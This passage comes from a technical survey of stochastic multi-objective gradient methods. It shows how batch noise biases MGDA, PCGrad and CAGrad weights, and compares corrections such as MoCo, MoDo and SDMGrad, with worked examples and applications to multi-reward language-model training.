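MGDA's weights depend on the gradients only through their Gram matrix, so the effect of the noise is easiest to see there. In expectation, noise adds the shared-noise covariance, C_12/B, to the off-diagonal inner product. It also adds each objective's own variance, V_k/B, to the diagonal entries, because there the noise in ĝ_k is multiplied by itself. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) points out that an inner product between gradients from two independent samples has no such excess. The correction known as double sampling is based on this.

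Suppose that the Gram matrix of a batch stays close to its expected value. Substituting the expected entries into the formula for the weight gives

ŵ_1 ≈ ( ‖g_2‖² − ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ + (V_2 − C_12)/B ) / ( ‖g_1 − g_2‖² + (V_1 + V_2 − 2C_12)/B ).

If the two noises are independent, C_12 is zero. As the noise grows relative to the gradients, the weight then approaches V_2/(V_1 + V_2).

The same limit exists for any number of objectives. With independent noise, the quantity that MGDA minimises is approximately

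‖g_w‖² + (1/B) Σ w_k² V_k.

When noise dominates, only the sum over V_k matters. At the minimum, with the weights constrained to add up to one, 2w_k V_k must be equal for every objective, and therefore

w_k = (1/V_k) / Σ_j (1/V_j).

Statisticians use these inverse-variance weights to average independent measurements of a single quantity, because the weights minimize the noise in the average. MGDA produces the same weights because noise accounts for nearly all the length of its input vectors, so the shortest average is also the least noisy one. The weights no longer depend on the inner product ⟨g_1, g_2⟩, so they are the same whether the two objectives agree, conflict or are unrelated.

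These weights can be quite lopsided. Suppose two rewards each take the value 0 or 1. The first is 1 for half the completions, and the second, a safety reward, is 0 for only one completion in a hundred. If the score vectors have similar lengths throughout, V_k is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward, which is 0.25 for the first reward and 0.0099 for the safety reward. If shared noise is negligible and the batch is large enough to contain a fair number of harmful completions, the safety reward gets about 96 per cent of the weight. It would get the same share if it were irrelevant to the other objective. Multiplying the safety reward by 5 would multiply its variance by 25 and bring the weights to about one half each.

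### The worked example with noise

The earlier illustration had gradients of norm 1 and 2 at an angle of 120 degrees. With exact gradients, MGDA gave objective 1 a weight of 5/7, or 0.71, and both objectives improved at rate 3/7. Adding independent noise with expected squared length 40 to the first gradient and 10 to the second makes the noise scale 40 times the batch size for objective 1 and 2.5 times for objective 2. The first ratio is comparable to the ratio of 29 produced by a noise scale of 30,000 and a batch of 1,024 completions.

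The expected Gram matrix has 41 and 14 on the diagonal and still −1 off it, so

ŵ_1 ≈ (14 + 1)/(41 + 14 + 2) = 15/57 ≈ 0.26.

The expected update is about 0.26g_1 + 0.74g_2. On average, this update makes objective 1 worse, changing it at a rate of about −0.47, and improves objective 2 at a rate of about 2.68. Both objectives would improve only if the weight of objective 1 were between 0.5 and 0.8.

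Larger batches divide both noise terms by the same factor:

| Batch size | Weight of objective 1 | Rate for objective 1 | Rate for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.26 | −0.47 | 2.68 |
| 4 times larger | 0.38 | −0.23 | 2.08 |
| 10 times larger | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 40 times larger | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Exact gradients | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

MGDA needs a batch ten times as large for its expected update to match the plain average of the two gradients, which requires no weights.

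Fixing the weights at 5/7 and 2/7 and applying them to the noisy gradients gives an expected rate of 3/7 for both objectives. Each step is noisier, with an expected squared length of 21. MGDA's weights reduce this to 8, but they do so by turning the update in the wrong direction.

### When the weights fluctuate

The calculation assumes that the Gram matrix varies little from batch to batch, which is more accurate when the noise occupies more directions. If independent noise spreads evenly over n directions, the inner product of two noise vectors typically has magnitude 1/√n times the product of their lengths, and their squared lengths vary by a fraction of about √(2/n). In the illustration with n = 100, the weight of objective 1 varies by about 0.04 either side of 0.26, and the covariance term is about one per cent as long as the weight error.

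Without the covariance term, the expected update is a weighted average of the true gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This average can be zero only at a Pareto-stationary point, so MGDA would still head for the Pareto-stationary set, but the noise variances would affect where on it training settles. A large covariance term can do more damage, because it can cancel this average at a point where all objectives could still improve.

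The weights on the gradients can vary from batch to batch even when the model has billions of parameters. The noise may lie mostly in a few directions, a small number of completions with large score vectors may dominate a batch, and a reward for a rare event may give a gradient estimate of exactly zero in one batch and a large one in the next.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, constructed an example to show the effect of fluctuating weights. It has two losses to minimise and two parameters, x and y. At the point (0, 0.4), the sampled gradient of loss 1 is (2, −3.2) or (10, 4.8) with equal probability. The sampled gradient of loss 2 is (−2, −3.2) or (−10, 4.8), also with equal probability. The true gradients are (6, 0.8) and (−6, 0.8). MGDA would combine these into a step of 0.8 straight down, towards the Pareto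 optimal points on the line y = 0.

In half of all batches, the sampled gradient is short for one loss and long for the other. MGDA gives the short gradient 76 per cent of the weight, and a descent step along a short gradient moves up. The expected step over the four equally likely combinations is about 0.25 upwards, which increases both losses. PCGrad also moves up on average at this point, by about 0.09, and so does CAGrad if its constant c is above roughly 0.6. Zhou and colleagues prove that none of the three methods converges to a Pareto optimal point in this problem.

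The reversal depends on drawing the two gradients separately. If one shared draw determines both, they are always either both short or both long. MGDA then weights the losses equally in every batch, and its expected step is again 0.8 down. PCGrad's expected step also points down.

### Shared completions

Language-model training usually resembles the shared draw, because all rewards score the same completions. But the cancellation in Zhou and colleagues' example depends on the example's symmetry, and shared noise can also make MGDA's weights worse.

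The noise enters the approximate weight formula only through V_2 − C_12 and V_1 + V_2 − 2C_12. If the two objectives had identical noise, both expressions would be zero and the formula would give the exact weights. This is because MGDA's choice between two objectives depends on the difference between their gradients, and noise common to both gradients cancels in that difference.

The result is different when the variances are unequal. In the worked example, the covariance c = C_12/B can lie anywhere between −20 and 20, and the weight of objective 1 is (15 − c)/(57 − 2c). For c = 10, a correlation of one half, this weight falls from 0.26 to 0.14 and the objective's rate falls to −0.73. For c = −10, the weight is 0.32 and the rate is −0.35. Once c reaches 15, MGDA gives objective 1 no weight, because mixing in any of its noisier gradient would only lengthen the average.

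Sharing completions therefore helps when the rewards produce similar amounts of noise and rise and fall together. A correctness reward and a rarely triggered safety reward would produce different amounts of noise, even on the same completions.

### Lost guarantees

MGDA stops at a Pareto-stationary point when its gradients are exact, but its update there is almost never zero when they are sampled. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent also keeps moving at an optimum, but its steps there average to zero, while MGDA's steps at a Pareto-stationary point may not.

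For example, if the gradients in the illustration instead point in opposite directions, with norms still 1 and 2, then weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make their combination zero, so the point is Pareto stationary. With the same noise as before, MGDA's weight for objective 1 is about 16/59, or 0.27. Its expected update improves objective 2 at rate 2.37 and worsens objective 1 at rate 1.19. Training therefore drifts away from this point in favour of objective 2, although fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would keep it there on average.

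MGDA's other guarantee was that its update d improves every objective at a rate of at least ‖d‖². The proof works for any set of vectors, so it holds for the sampled gradients in every batch: if d̂ is the sampled update, then ⟨ĝ_k, d̂⟩ ≥ ‖d̂‖². For the true gradients, Chen's proof has an additional noise term. In the ascent convention, it reads

⟨g_k, d̂⟩ ≥ ‖d̂‖² − ⟨ε_k, d̂⟩ ≥ ½‖d̂‖² − ½‖ε_k‖².

The right-hand side is positive only if the update is longer than the noise in ĝ_k. With two objectives and steady weights, this almost never happens when independent noise dominates, because the squared length of the update is then close to V_1V_2/((V_1 + V_2)B), which is smaller than both V_1/B and V_2/B.

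In the worked example, the update has an expected squared length of about 10, and both objectives seem to improve at that rate when measured against the sampled gradients. Their true rates are −0.47 and 2.68. The difference arises because the update contains some of each estimate's noise, so taking the inner product of the two multiplies that noise by itself. A training log that recorded ⟨ĝ_k, d̂⟩ would therefore show steady progress on an objective that was getting worse.

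### PCGrad and CAGrad

Fernnado and colleagues describe PCGrad and CAGrad as biased alongside SMG. Zhou and colleagues make the common cause explicit by writing all of these updates as weighted sums of the gradients, with weights computed from the same noisy gradients. For PCGrad with two conflicting objectives, the coefficient of ĝ_1 is

½( 1 − ⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩/‖ĝ_1‖² ),

and that of ĝ_2 is the same with ‖ĝ_2‖² in the denominator. These coefficients need not sum to one, but they are nonlinear and share the noise of the vectors they multiply, so the argument carries over.

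Noise biases PCGrad in a different direction, toward the plain average of the gradients. Independent noise does not change the expected inner product, but it increases the squared norms that PCGrad divides by. PCGrad's correction therefore shrinks, and both coefficients approach one half. In the worked example, they fall from 1 and 0.63 to 0.51 and 0.54. PCGrad also decides whether to project based on the sign of a noisy inner product. With noise in 100 directions, that sign would be wrong in about a third of batches, though the correction is by then so small that the error hardly matters.

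CAGrad starts from the average gradient and adds a push along a weighted gradient, which it chooses using noisy inner products. With c = 1/2 in the worked example, it puts the whole push on objective 2, which has the shorter estimate. The following table gives the rates of improvement along the expected updates, rescaled to length one as in the earlier comparison without noise:

| Update rule | Objective 1, exact gradients | Objective 1, noisy gradients | Objective 2, noisy gradients |
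|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| PCGrad | 0.33 | −0.03 | 1.76 |
| CAGrad with c = 1/2 | 0.45 | −0.27 | 1.94 |
| MGDA | 0.65 | −0.35 | 1.97 |

The noise has reversed the ranking of the four rules on objective 1. With exact gradients, rules that adapt their weights more to the gradients protect the worst-off objective better, but here they harm it more. Noise does not always cause this reversal. If the noise in the second gradient had more than 2.5 times the expected squared length of the noise in the first, MGDA's error would favour objective 1 instead.

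Experiments with image models also suggest that noise harms some methods more than others. Zhou and colleagues trained networks for segmentation and depth estimation on Cityscapes street scenes, with and without smoothing the gradient weights over successive steps. Smoothing raised the segmentation score on test images from 66.3 to 73.2 for MGDA, but only from 75.1 to 75.6 for CAGrad and from 75.3 to 75.4 for PCGrad. Zhou and colleagues suggest that PCGrad is less affected because it doesn't change gradients that don't conflict. Another possible reason is that its correction shrinks under noise.

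### Experiments on the cost of the bias

The best-known demonstration is a toy experiment by Fernando and colleagues, using a problem with two losses and two parameters that Liu and colleagues designed for CAGrad. Fernando and colleagues ran SMG, PCGrad and CAGrad for 70,000 steps from three starting points, adding Gaussian noise with mean zero to each gradient. MGDA, which received exact gradients for comparison, reached the Pareto front from every starting point, while each of the three noisy methods missed it from at least one. Their own method, MoCo, replaces the latest gradients with running averages and reached the front every time under the same noise. A second version with five starting points had the same outcome, and some runs of the three noisy methods ended where both losses could still have fallen.

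Fernando and colleagues attribute the failures to a biased update that does not become zero. That fits the theory. With only two parameters, the weights must fluctuate a great deal, and the covariance term can then keep a method off the Pareto front. They also estimated the bias directly by averaging ten sampled updates at each point along a run and comparing the average with the exact MGDA update. On some runs, SMG's error did not decay. However, part of the measured error is ordinary noise, because an average of ten updates still contains about a third of the noise in a single update.

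The experiment has no noise-free runs of PCGrad or CAGrad for comparison, so something other than bias may explain their failures. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023) repeats the noisy test with slightly different starting points and includes plain gradient descent on the average loss. PCGrad and CAGrad can miss the front there too, but so can plain gradient descent, which gets stuck because the gradient of one loss dominates. Its update is unbiased, so missing the front in this problem does not prove bias. PCGrad may fail partly because noise brings its update close to the plain average, which already has trouble with this problem.

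A comparison by Zhou and colleagues isolates the weights better. They trained a small network to recognise two overlapping digits, once with MGDA's usual weights and once with smoothed ones. For a given batch size the two versions draw equally large batches, so the main difference between them is how they compute the weights. The final losses, averaged over three runs, were:

| Weights and digit | Batch of 8 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 2 |
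|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA, left digit | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| MGDA, right digit | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Smoothed, left digit | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Smoothed, right digit | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Quartering the batch raised MGDA's losses by 50 to 60 per cent, but the smoothed version's by only about 15 per cent, so noise in the weights causes most of the increase in this task. Smoothing makes the weights steadier without correcting their average, so these results mainly reflect the covariance term. In a model whose weights are already steady but wrong, as in the worked example, smoothing would leave the weight of objective 1 at about 0.26.

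## Methods that correct the bias: larger batches, running averages and independent samples

MGDA's weights are biased because MGDA computes them from noisy gradients. Sampling more completions for each update reduces the noise and therefore the bias, but generating text takes a lot of compute. Several methods instead average over past batches or compute the weights from two independent batches, whose noise is uncorrelated.

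### SMG: growing batches

Liu and Vicente's convergence proofs require the bias of each step to stay within a limit, and their version of SMG meets it by increasing the batch size B in proportion to the step number t. The variance V_k/B of each gradient estimate then falls as 1/t, so the weight error and the covariance term both shrink towards zero.

In the worked example, MGDA gave objective 1 a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.71, and a batch 40 times as large raised the weight to 0.64. SMG would reach that weight at step 40 if the true gradients stayed the same.

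Suppose the batch starts at 1,024 completions and grows by 1,024 at each step. Step 100 then needs 102,400 completions, and the first 100 steps together need about 5.2 million, roughly 50 times as many as with a fixed batch of 1,024. Memory use stays the same, because the software can add up the gradients over small groups of completions, but generation time grows with the batch. Fernando and colleagues make this objection for reinforcement learning in general, where growing batches require more and more roll-outs for each policy gradient.

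Chen also lists a variant called ASSMG, which tests the relative error of the gradients and enlarges the batch accordingly. Its convergence result doesn't bound the total number of samples, so the number needed is unknown in advance.

### CR-MOGM: averaging the weights

Zhou and colleagues keep the batch size fixed and smooth the weights, in a method they call CR-MOGM (correlation-reduced stochastic multi-objective gradient manipulation). At each step, it computes MGDA's weights ŵ_t from the current batch and mixes them into a running average:

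w̄_t = (1 − β) w̄_{t−1} + β ŵ_t.

The averaging rate β is the share of the running average that comes from the newest weights. The parameter update is Σ w̄_{t,k} ĝ_k, which still uses the current batch's gradients.

The old average w̄_{t−1} does not depend on the current batch's noise ε_k, so E(w̄_{t−1,k} ε_k) = 0. Only the newest weights contribute to the covariance term, which becomes

β Σ E(ŵ_k ε_k).

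With β = 0.1, this is a tenth of MGDA's covariance term. *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024) explains CR-MOGM in the same way, saying that giving most of the weight to past values can correct a wrong update direction.

In the two-parameter example of Zhou and colleagues, MGDA's expected step was 0.25 upwards, although the exact step was 0.8 downwards. The sampled weights average one half, which is correct, so the covariance term causes the entire error. With β = 0.1, the expected step is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.7 downwards, if training stays near that point long enough for the running average to settle.

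Smoothing leaves the weight error in place, as in the worked example.

*Safe and Balanced* (2024) applies this smoothing to policy gradients from sampled trajectories in reinforcement learning with safety constraints. It attributes the failure of gradient-combining methods mainly to the correlation between weights and gradients, and considers either reducing the variance of the policy-gradient estimates toward zero or smoothing the weights. Only the first remedy would also remove the error in the weights.

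CR-MOGM needs no extra completions and stores only K extra numbers, but it still computes K separate gradients at every step. In their survey, Chen and colleagues mention a related method that updates the weights only every τ steps. Between updates the weights are constant, so a single backward pass would be enough, as with scalarisation.

### MoCo: averaging the gradients

MoCo, the method of Fernando and colleagues, averages the gradients before it computes the weights. For each objective it keeps a tracking variable y_k, a vector as large as the model. Writing y_w for the weighted sum Σ w_k y_k, and changing the signs for ascent, its three updates are

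y_k ← y_k + β(ĝ_k − y_k),

w_k ← w_k − γ(⟨y_k, y_w⟩ + ρw_k), followed by a projection,

θ ← θ + η y_w.

The first update moves each tracking variable a fraction β of the way towards the latest gradient estimate. MoCo also shortens y_k if it exceeds a preset maximum length.

The second update takes one small step towards MGDA's weights instead of solving for them. The inner product ⟨y_k, y_w⟩ estimates how fast the current combined direction improves objective k, so the update shifts weight from objectives that improve quickly to those that improve slowly. The projection then replaces the result with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The small constant ρ pulls the weights towards equal values, which makes the best weights unique and keeps them from jumping when the gradients change slightly.

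The third update moves the model along the weighted tracking variables. All three updates use the values from the start of the step, so a new batch does not affect the parameters until the next step.

To see how much noise remains, write the tracking variable as a sum over past batches. The estimate from s steps ago has weight β(1 − β)^s. If the batches are independent and each estimate has variance V, the variance of y_k settles at

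β²V(1 + (1 − β)² + (1 − β)⁴ + …) = βV/(2 − β).

With β = 0.1 this is V/19, the same reduction as a batch 19 times as large would give, but without sampling more completions. In the worked example, the expected squared noise falls from 40 and 10 to about 2.1 and 0.5. Minimising ‖y_w‖² then gives objective 1 a weight of about 0.57 instead of 0.26, and both objectives improve in expectation, at rates of about 0.15 and 1.13.

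Averaging also helps with rare events, such as harmful completions. If a batch contains none, SMG's update is zero, but MoCo's tracking variable for safety shrinks by only a tenth.

The disadvantage of averaging is lag, because past gradients were computed with earlier versions of the policy. Their average age is (1 − β)/β steps, which is 9 steps for β = 0.1 and 99 for β = 0.01. If the true gradient changes by a constant vector v at each step, then with β = 0.1 the tracking variable is off by 9v on average, however large the batches are.

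Chen's error bound shows the trade-off. Let e be the total expected squared error of the tracking variables, σ² the total variance of the batch gradients, and L a limit on how fast the gradients change as the parameters move. Then

e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − β)e_t + β²σ² + 3KL²η² E‖d_t‖²/β,

where d_t is the update direction. Setting e_{t+1} equal to e_t gives a long-run error of at most

βσ² + 3KL²η² E‖d‖²/β².

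Halving β halves the noise term but quadruples the lag term. Halving the learning rate η as well returns the lag term to its original size, but each step then moves the parameters half as far.

MoCo can't correct bias in the gradient estimator itself. Its tracking variable approaches the estimator's mean μ_k, which includes any distortion from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The tracking variables also take up memory throughout training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, three of them need 3 × 7 billion × 4 bytes = 84 GB at four bytes per number. The AdamW optimiser already keeps two vectors, each the size of one tracking variable, but it doesn't need more of them as the number of rewards increases.

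### MoCo+: correcting the lag

MoCo+, a later extension, corrects the running average for the movement of the parameters. According to Chen, it first moves the model from θ_old to θ_new, then draws a new batch and evaluates the gradients at both settings on that same batch:

y_k ← ĝ_k(θ_new) + (1 − β)(y_k − ĝ_k(θ_old)).

If the old y_k had mean g_k(θ_old), the terms in the last brackets cancel in expectation and the new y_k has mean g_k(θ_new), so it does not lag on average. The correction adds little noise because sampling errors on the same data at two nearby parameter settings are similar and mostly cancel.

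In supervised learning, MoCo+ needs about twice as many gradient evaluations as MoCo. Over T updates with batches of size B, Chen counts B(2T + 1) for MoCo+ and B(T + 1) for MoCo.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, since the completions themselves come from the policy. If the new batch comes from θ_new, an unbiased estimate of the gradient at θ_old has to multiply each completion's contribution by the importance weight

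π_old(y | x) / π_new(y | x).

For a whole completion, this ratio is a product over all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. Suppose a completion has 1,000 tokens and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the logarithm of the full ratio is roughly normal, the importance weight has mean 1 and variance e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the variance is e^2.5 − 1, or about 11. A few completions then dominate the estimate, and the weights would reintroduce the noise that MoCo+ is meant to cancel.

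MoCo+ therefore suits language models only when each update changes the policy very little. It also has to store the old parameters, which adds 28 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter.

### Double sampling in MoDo

A method can also remove the noise from the expected Gram matrix without averaging over past steps. Let ĝ_k be the estimate of g_k from one batch and ĝ′_j the estimate of g_j from a second, independent batch. The mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means, so for each coordinate i of the gradients,

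E( ĝ_{k,i} ĝ′_{j,i} ) = E( ĝ_{k,i} ) E( ĝ′_{j,i} ) = g_{k,i} g_{j,i}.

Adding up the coordinates gives

E⟨ĝ_k, ĝ′_j⟩ = ⟨g_k, g_j⟩.

The identity also holds when k and j are the same objective, so the squared lengths on the diagonal of the Gram matrix are correct on average. If the weights w were fixed before either batch was drawn, multiplying by w_j and adding up over j gives

E⟨ĝ_k, ĝ′_w⟩ = ⟨g_k, g_w⟩, where ĝ′_w = Σ w_j ĝ′_j.

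The right-hand side is the derivative of ½‖g_w‖² with respect to w_k. Two independent batches therefore give an unbiased estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. With one batch used twice, the expected value would be

⟨g_k, g_w⟩ + (w_k V_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j C_kj)/B,

and the V_k term would push weight away from noisy objectives.

Chen and colleagues introduced MoDo in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*. Its weight update is the same as MoCo's except that ⟨ĝ_k, ĝ′_w⟩ replaces ⟨y_k, y_w⟩, so it needs no tracking variables. It then moves the parameters along a weighted combination of fresh gradients, averaged over two batches.

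In the published formulas, the parameter step uses a later pair of batches than the weight step. That makes the weights independent of the gradients they multiply, so the covariance term is zero. A program that uses the same pair for both steps needs fewer completions but brings back some covariance, proportional to the weight step size γ.

A small step is linear in the unbiased inner-product estimates, so their errors can average out over many steps. Putting the same estimates into MGDA's formula would still give biased weights, because the formula divides one estimate by another. The double-sampled matrix also may not be a valid Gram matrix. In the worked example, with noise spread evenly over 100 directions, its estimate of ‖g_1‖² has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 4, so it is negative for roughly 40 per cent of pairs of batches.

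### SDMGrad's pull towards a chosen direction

SDMGrad, from *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, combines double sampling with a preference for a chosen direction. Let g_0 = Σ w̃_k g_k be the gradient for some fixed weights w̃, such as equal weights. SDMGrad adds a term for progress along g_0 to MGDA's problem:

maximise over d: min_k ⟨g_k, d⟩ − ½‖d‖² + λ⟨g_0, d⟩.

The same exchange of maximum and minimum as for MGDA gives

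d = g_w + λg_0, where w minimises ½‖g_w + λg_0‖².

With λ = 0 this is MGDA, and with a very large λ it is scalarisation with the weights w̃.

A change of variables shows what values in between do. The update equals (1 + λ) Σ u_k g_k, with

u_k = (w_k + λw̃_k)/(1 + λ).

The u_k are non-negative and sum to one, and no u_k can be smaller than λw̃_k/(1 + λ). SDMGrad therefore solves MGDA's problem with a minimum weight for every objective. With two objectives, equal preferences and λ = 1, both effective weights lie between 1/4 and 3/4. The exact MGDA weights of 5/7 and 2/7 in the worked example are within these limits, so the pull would not change the direction in that case. The limits matter when noise makes the weights lopsided. The rarely triggered safety reward that received 96 per cent of the weight in an earlier illustration could receive at most 75 per cent.

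Each training step of SDMGrad has an inner loop and a parameter step. The inner loop starts from the previous step's final weights and repeats the following S times:

1. Draw two independent batches from the current policy.
2. Use the second batch to estimate the combined direction, ĝ′_w + λĝ′_0.
3. Take its inner product with each ĝ_k from the first batch.
4. Reduce each w_k in proportion to its inner product, and project the weights.

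SDMGrad then draws another fresh batch and updates θ along ĝ_w + λĝ_0, using the weights from the inner loop. The fresh batch removes the covariance term, and a longer inner loop can reduce the weight error.

A training step therefore needs 2S + 1 batches. With S = 10 and batches of 1,024, each update uses 21,504 completions. With S = 1 and a total of 1,024 completions, each batch has about 341, which triples the noise variance of the parameter step.

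Double sampling needs less memory than MoCo. One backward pass can compute the combined direction from the second batch because its weights are already known. The program can then compute the gradients ĝ_k from the first batch one at a time, take each inner product and discard the gradient. It needs to hold at most two model-sized vectors at once, however many rewards there are.

The table below illustrates the methods' resource requirements for three rewards and a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number. The memory column excludes the single gradient vector that ordinary training also needs.

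| Method | Batches of completions per update | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| SMG | 1, which keeps growing | 56 GB |
| CR-MOGM | 1 | 56 GB |
| MoCo | 1 | 84 GB |
| MoCo+ | 1, with gradients at two parameter settings | 112 GB |
| MoDo | 2, or 4 with a separate pair for the parameter step | 28 GB |
| SDMGrad | 2S + 1 | 28 GB |

When the number of objectives K is large, a variant called SDMGrad-OS computes each objective's gradient with probability n/K, so it computes n gradients on average. It multiplies each of these gradients by K/n to keep the estimates unbiased. If all rewards score the same completions, this saves backward passes but not generation time.

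### What independence requires with text

The double-sampling identity fails if the two batches share any source of randomness that affects both gradients. For language models, the batches can share completions, baselines or prompts.

Independent batches require separate completions. Splitting one large batch at random provides them, as long as the split ignores the rewards. Scoring the same completions with two reward functions does not produce two independent batches.

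The two halves should also have separate baselines. If a prompt has eight completions, four in each half, a leave-one-out mean over all eight puts rewards from each half into the other half's advantages. Computing the baseline separately in each half avoids this, but the smaller groups increase the variance of the advantages by a factor of (4/3)/(8/7), or about 1.17.

For the leave-one-out baseline, that precaution matters little. Take completions i and j of the same prompt, from different halves. Their advantages contain each other's rewards, but the score of each completion has mean zero. When the product of the two contributions is multiplied out, almost every extra term therefore averages to zero. Only the term in which each baseline contains the other completion's reward remains, and the expected inner product for that prompt becomes

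⟨g_i, g_j⟩ (1 + 1/(n − 1)²),

where g_i and g_j here stand for the prompt's gradients under the two rewards. For n = 8 the inflation is 2 per cent, and it is the same for every pair of objectives. This argument doesn't cover dividing by a standard deviation computed over both halves, because that division is nonlinear.

Prompts matter if the objective is an average over a large set of prompts and each batch samples only P of them. Let g_k(x) be the gradient for prompt x. If the two batches have separate completions but the same prompts, then

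E⟨ĝ_k, ĝ′_k⟩ = ‖g_k‖² + V_prompt/P,

where V_prompt is the variance of g_k(x) between prompts. The variance among completions of one prompt has disappeared, but the prompt variance is still there. Splitting each prompt's completions into two halves would remove most of the excess when the variance within prompts dominates, as Bansal and colleagues found in their experiments. Full independence requires different prompts in the two batches.

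### Unbiased weights can still be inaccurate

Double sampling makes each weight step correct on average, but a single step may be mostly noise. The worked example shows the consequences. With two objectives, and as long as the weights stay between 0 and 1, MoDo's expected weight step with ρ = 0 is

w_1 ← w_1 − (γ/2)(7w_1 − 5),

which pulls w_1 towards the correct value of 5/7. Sampling noise adds a random error to 7w_1 − 5. With the same noise as before in 100 directions, and two full batches, this error has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The following illustration holds the true gradients fixed and shows the long-run behaviour for several weight step sizes:

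| Weight step size γ | Updates to close half the gap to 5/7 | Typical deviation from 5/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 198 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1,980 | 0.01 |

With γ = 0.1, the weight often reaches the limit of 1, where the projection cuts off deviations on one side and biases the average weight again. With γ = 0.01, the weights are close to correct, a clear improvement over MGDA's 0.26, but a deviation in favour of one objective lasts for dozens of updates.

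Choosing γ is much harder when the signal is weaker. If the squared lengths of both true gradients were ten times smaller and the noise stayed the same, keeping the typical deviation at 0.07 would require a γ of about 0.0012. Closing half the gap would then take about 1,700 updates. In a run of a few hundred updates, the weights would stay near their starting values, so the method would in effect be scalarisation with those values. The policy also changes during training, so the correct weights may change faster than the estimated weights can follow.

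The right γ also depends on the units of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the inner products by 100, so γ has to be 100 times smaller for the same behaviour.

Chen and colleagues ran MoDo on a toy problem with two losses, using three starting points and different values of γ. With γ = 0, which reduces MoDo to scalarisation, two of the three runs got stuck. With γ = 0.01, MoDo behaved much like MGDA, and all three runs reached the Pareto front of the training losses. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with three loss functions. In that experiment, a larger γ brought the expected update closer to the conflict-avoidant direction but left the model further from Pareto stationarity on both training and test data.

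### Results on images and robot tasks

*Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* compares most of these methods on two image datasets, Cityscapes and NYU-v2. Its summary measure is the average percentage by which performance falls behind separate networks for each task, so lower is better:

| Method | Cityscapes | NYU-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 22.60 | 5.59 |
| MGDA | 44.14 | 1.38 |
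| CAGrad | 11.64 | 0.20 |
| MoCo | 9.90 | 0.16 |
| MoDo | 18.89 | 0.49 |
| SDMGrad | 7.79 | −4.84 |

All three corrected methods did better than MGDA on both datasets, but the results are averages over three runs without error estimates. One measurement, the absolute depth error, accounts for about 37 of MGDA's 44 points on Cityscapes. SDMGrad's result also reflects a search over ten values of λ. The comparison suggests that the corrections help, but the methods differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reducing the bias.

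The main reinforcement-learning test is MT10, a benchmark in which one network learns ten manipulation tasks with a simulated robot arm. Fernando and colleagues trained each method for 2 million steps, evaluated it every 10,000 steps, and reported its highest average success rate over five random seeds. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* followed the same set-up for SDMGrad. The success rates, with standard errors, were:

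| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain multi-task training | 0.49 ± 0.073 |
| PCGrad | 0.72 ± 0.022 |
| MoCo | 0.75 ± 0.050 |
| CAGrad | 0.83 ± 0.045 |
| SDMGrad | 0.84 ± 0.10 |
| CAGrad with MoCo's correction | 0.86 ± 0.022 |
| A separate agent for each task | 0.90 ± 0.032 |

Fernando and colleagues conclude that MoCo's correction improves CAGrad, but the difference is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the two results are independent. The difference between MoCo and PCGrad is just as small and uncertain. CAGrad without a correction did better than MoCo, which Fernando and colleagues attribute to CAGrad's focus on average performance across tasks. All the multi-gradient methods scored well above plain multi-task training, so the results support using a multi-gradient method, but they don't show that correcting the bias helps.

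Such results can vary between reports of the same method. SDMGrad's comparison lists Nash-MTL with a success rate of 0.91 ± 0.03 from its original paper and 0.80 ± 0.13 from a later reproduction. That gap is larger than the one between MoCo and CAGrad.

*Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* used double sampling for SDMGrad on the image tasks but single sampling for reinforcement learning, because running every episode twice would take much more time. SDMGrad's score on MT10 is therefore not evidence about double sampling. The implementation also normalises each task's gradient to length one. If noise dominates, the normalised gradients are nearly orthogonal, so with single sampling the best weights are close to equal.

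MT10 also differs considerably from language-model training. The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, repeatedly samples from stored experience, here in batches of 1,280. It computes the policy's gradient by differentiating through a learned critic, which REINFORCE does not do. Each objective in MT10 is a different task with its own experience, so the noise is largely independent across the ten gradients, unlike the noise when several rewards are computed on the same completions.

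## What the convergence theorems guarantee for policy gradients

The experiments on images and robot tasks can't isolate the effect of correcting the bias. Each method also has a convergence theorem, which bounds how far training can be from its goal after T steps. The theorems concern two goals, reaching a nearly Pareto-stationary point and following the conflict-avoidant direction on the way there.

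### Stationarity and direction

The usual measure of stationarity is the squared length of the exact MGDA update,

R(θ) = min over w: ‖g_w‖²,

which is zero exactly at the Pareto-stationary points. Most theorems limit the average of R over the T steps of a run. This amounts to a guarantee for a checkpoint picked at random, and Chen points out that the last checkpoint has no guarantee of its own.

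The conflict-avoidant distance ‖E(d̂) − d‖ measures how far the expected value of the sampled update d̂ is from the conflict-avoidant direction d. In the worked example, noise lowered the weight of objective 1 from 0.71 to 0.26, which puts the expected update at a distance of about 1.19 from d, larger than d's own length of 0.65.

Scalarisation achieves the first goal without any correction. With fixed weights w, the standard analysis of stochastic gradient ascent gives

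average of ‖g_w‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + LηV_w/B,

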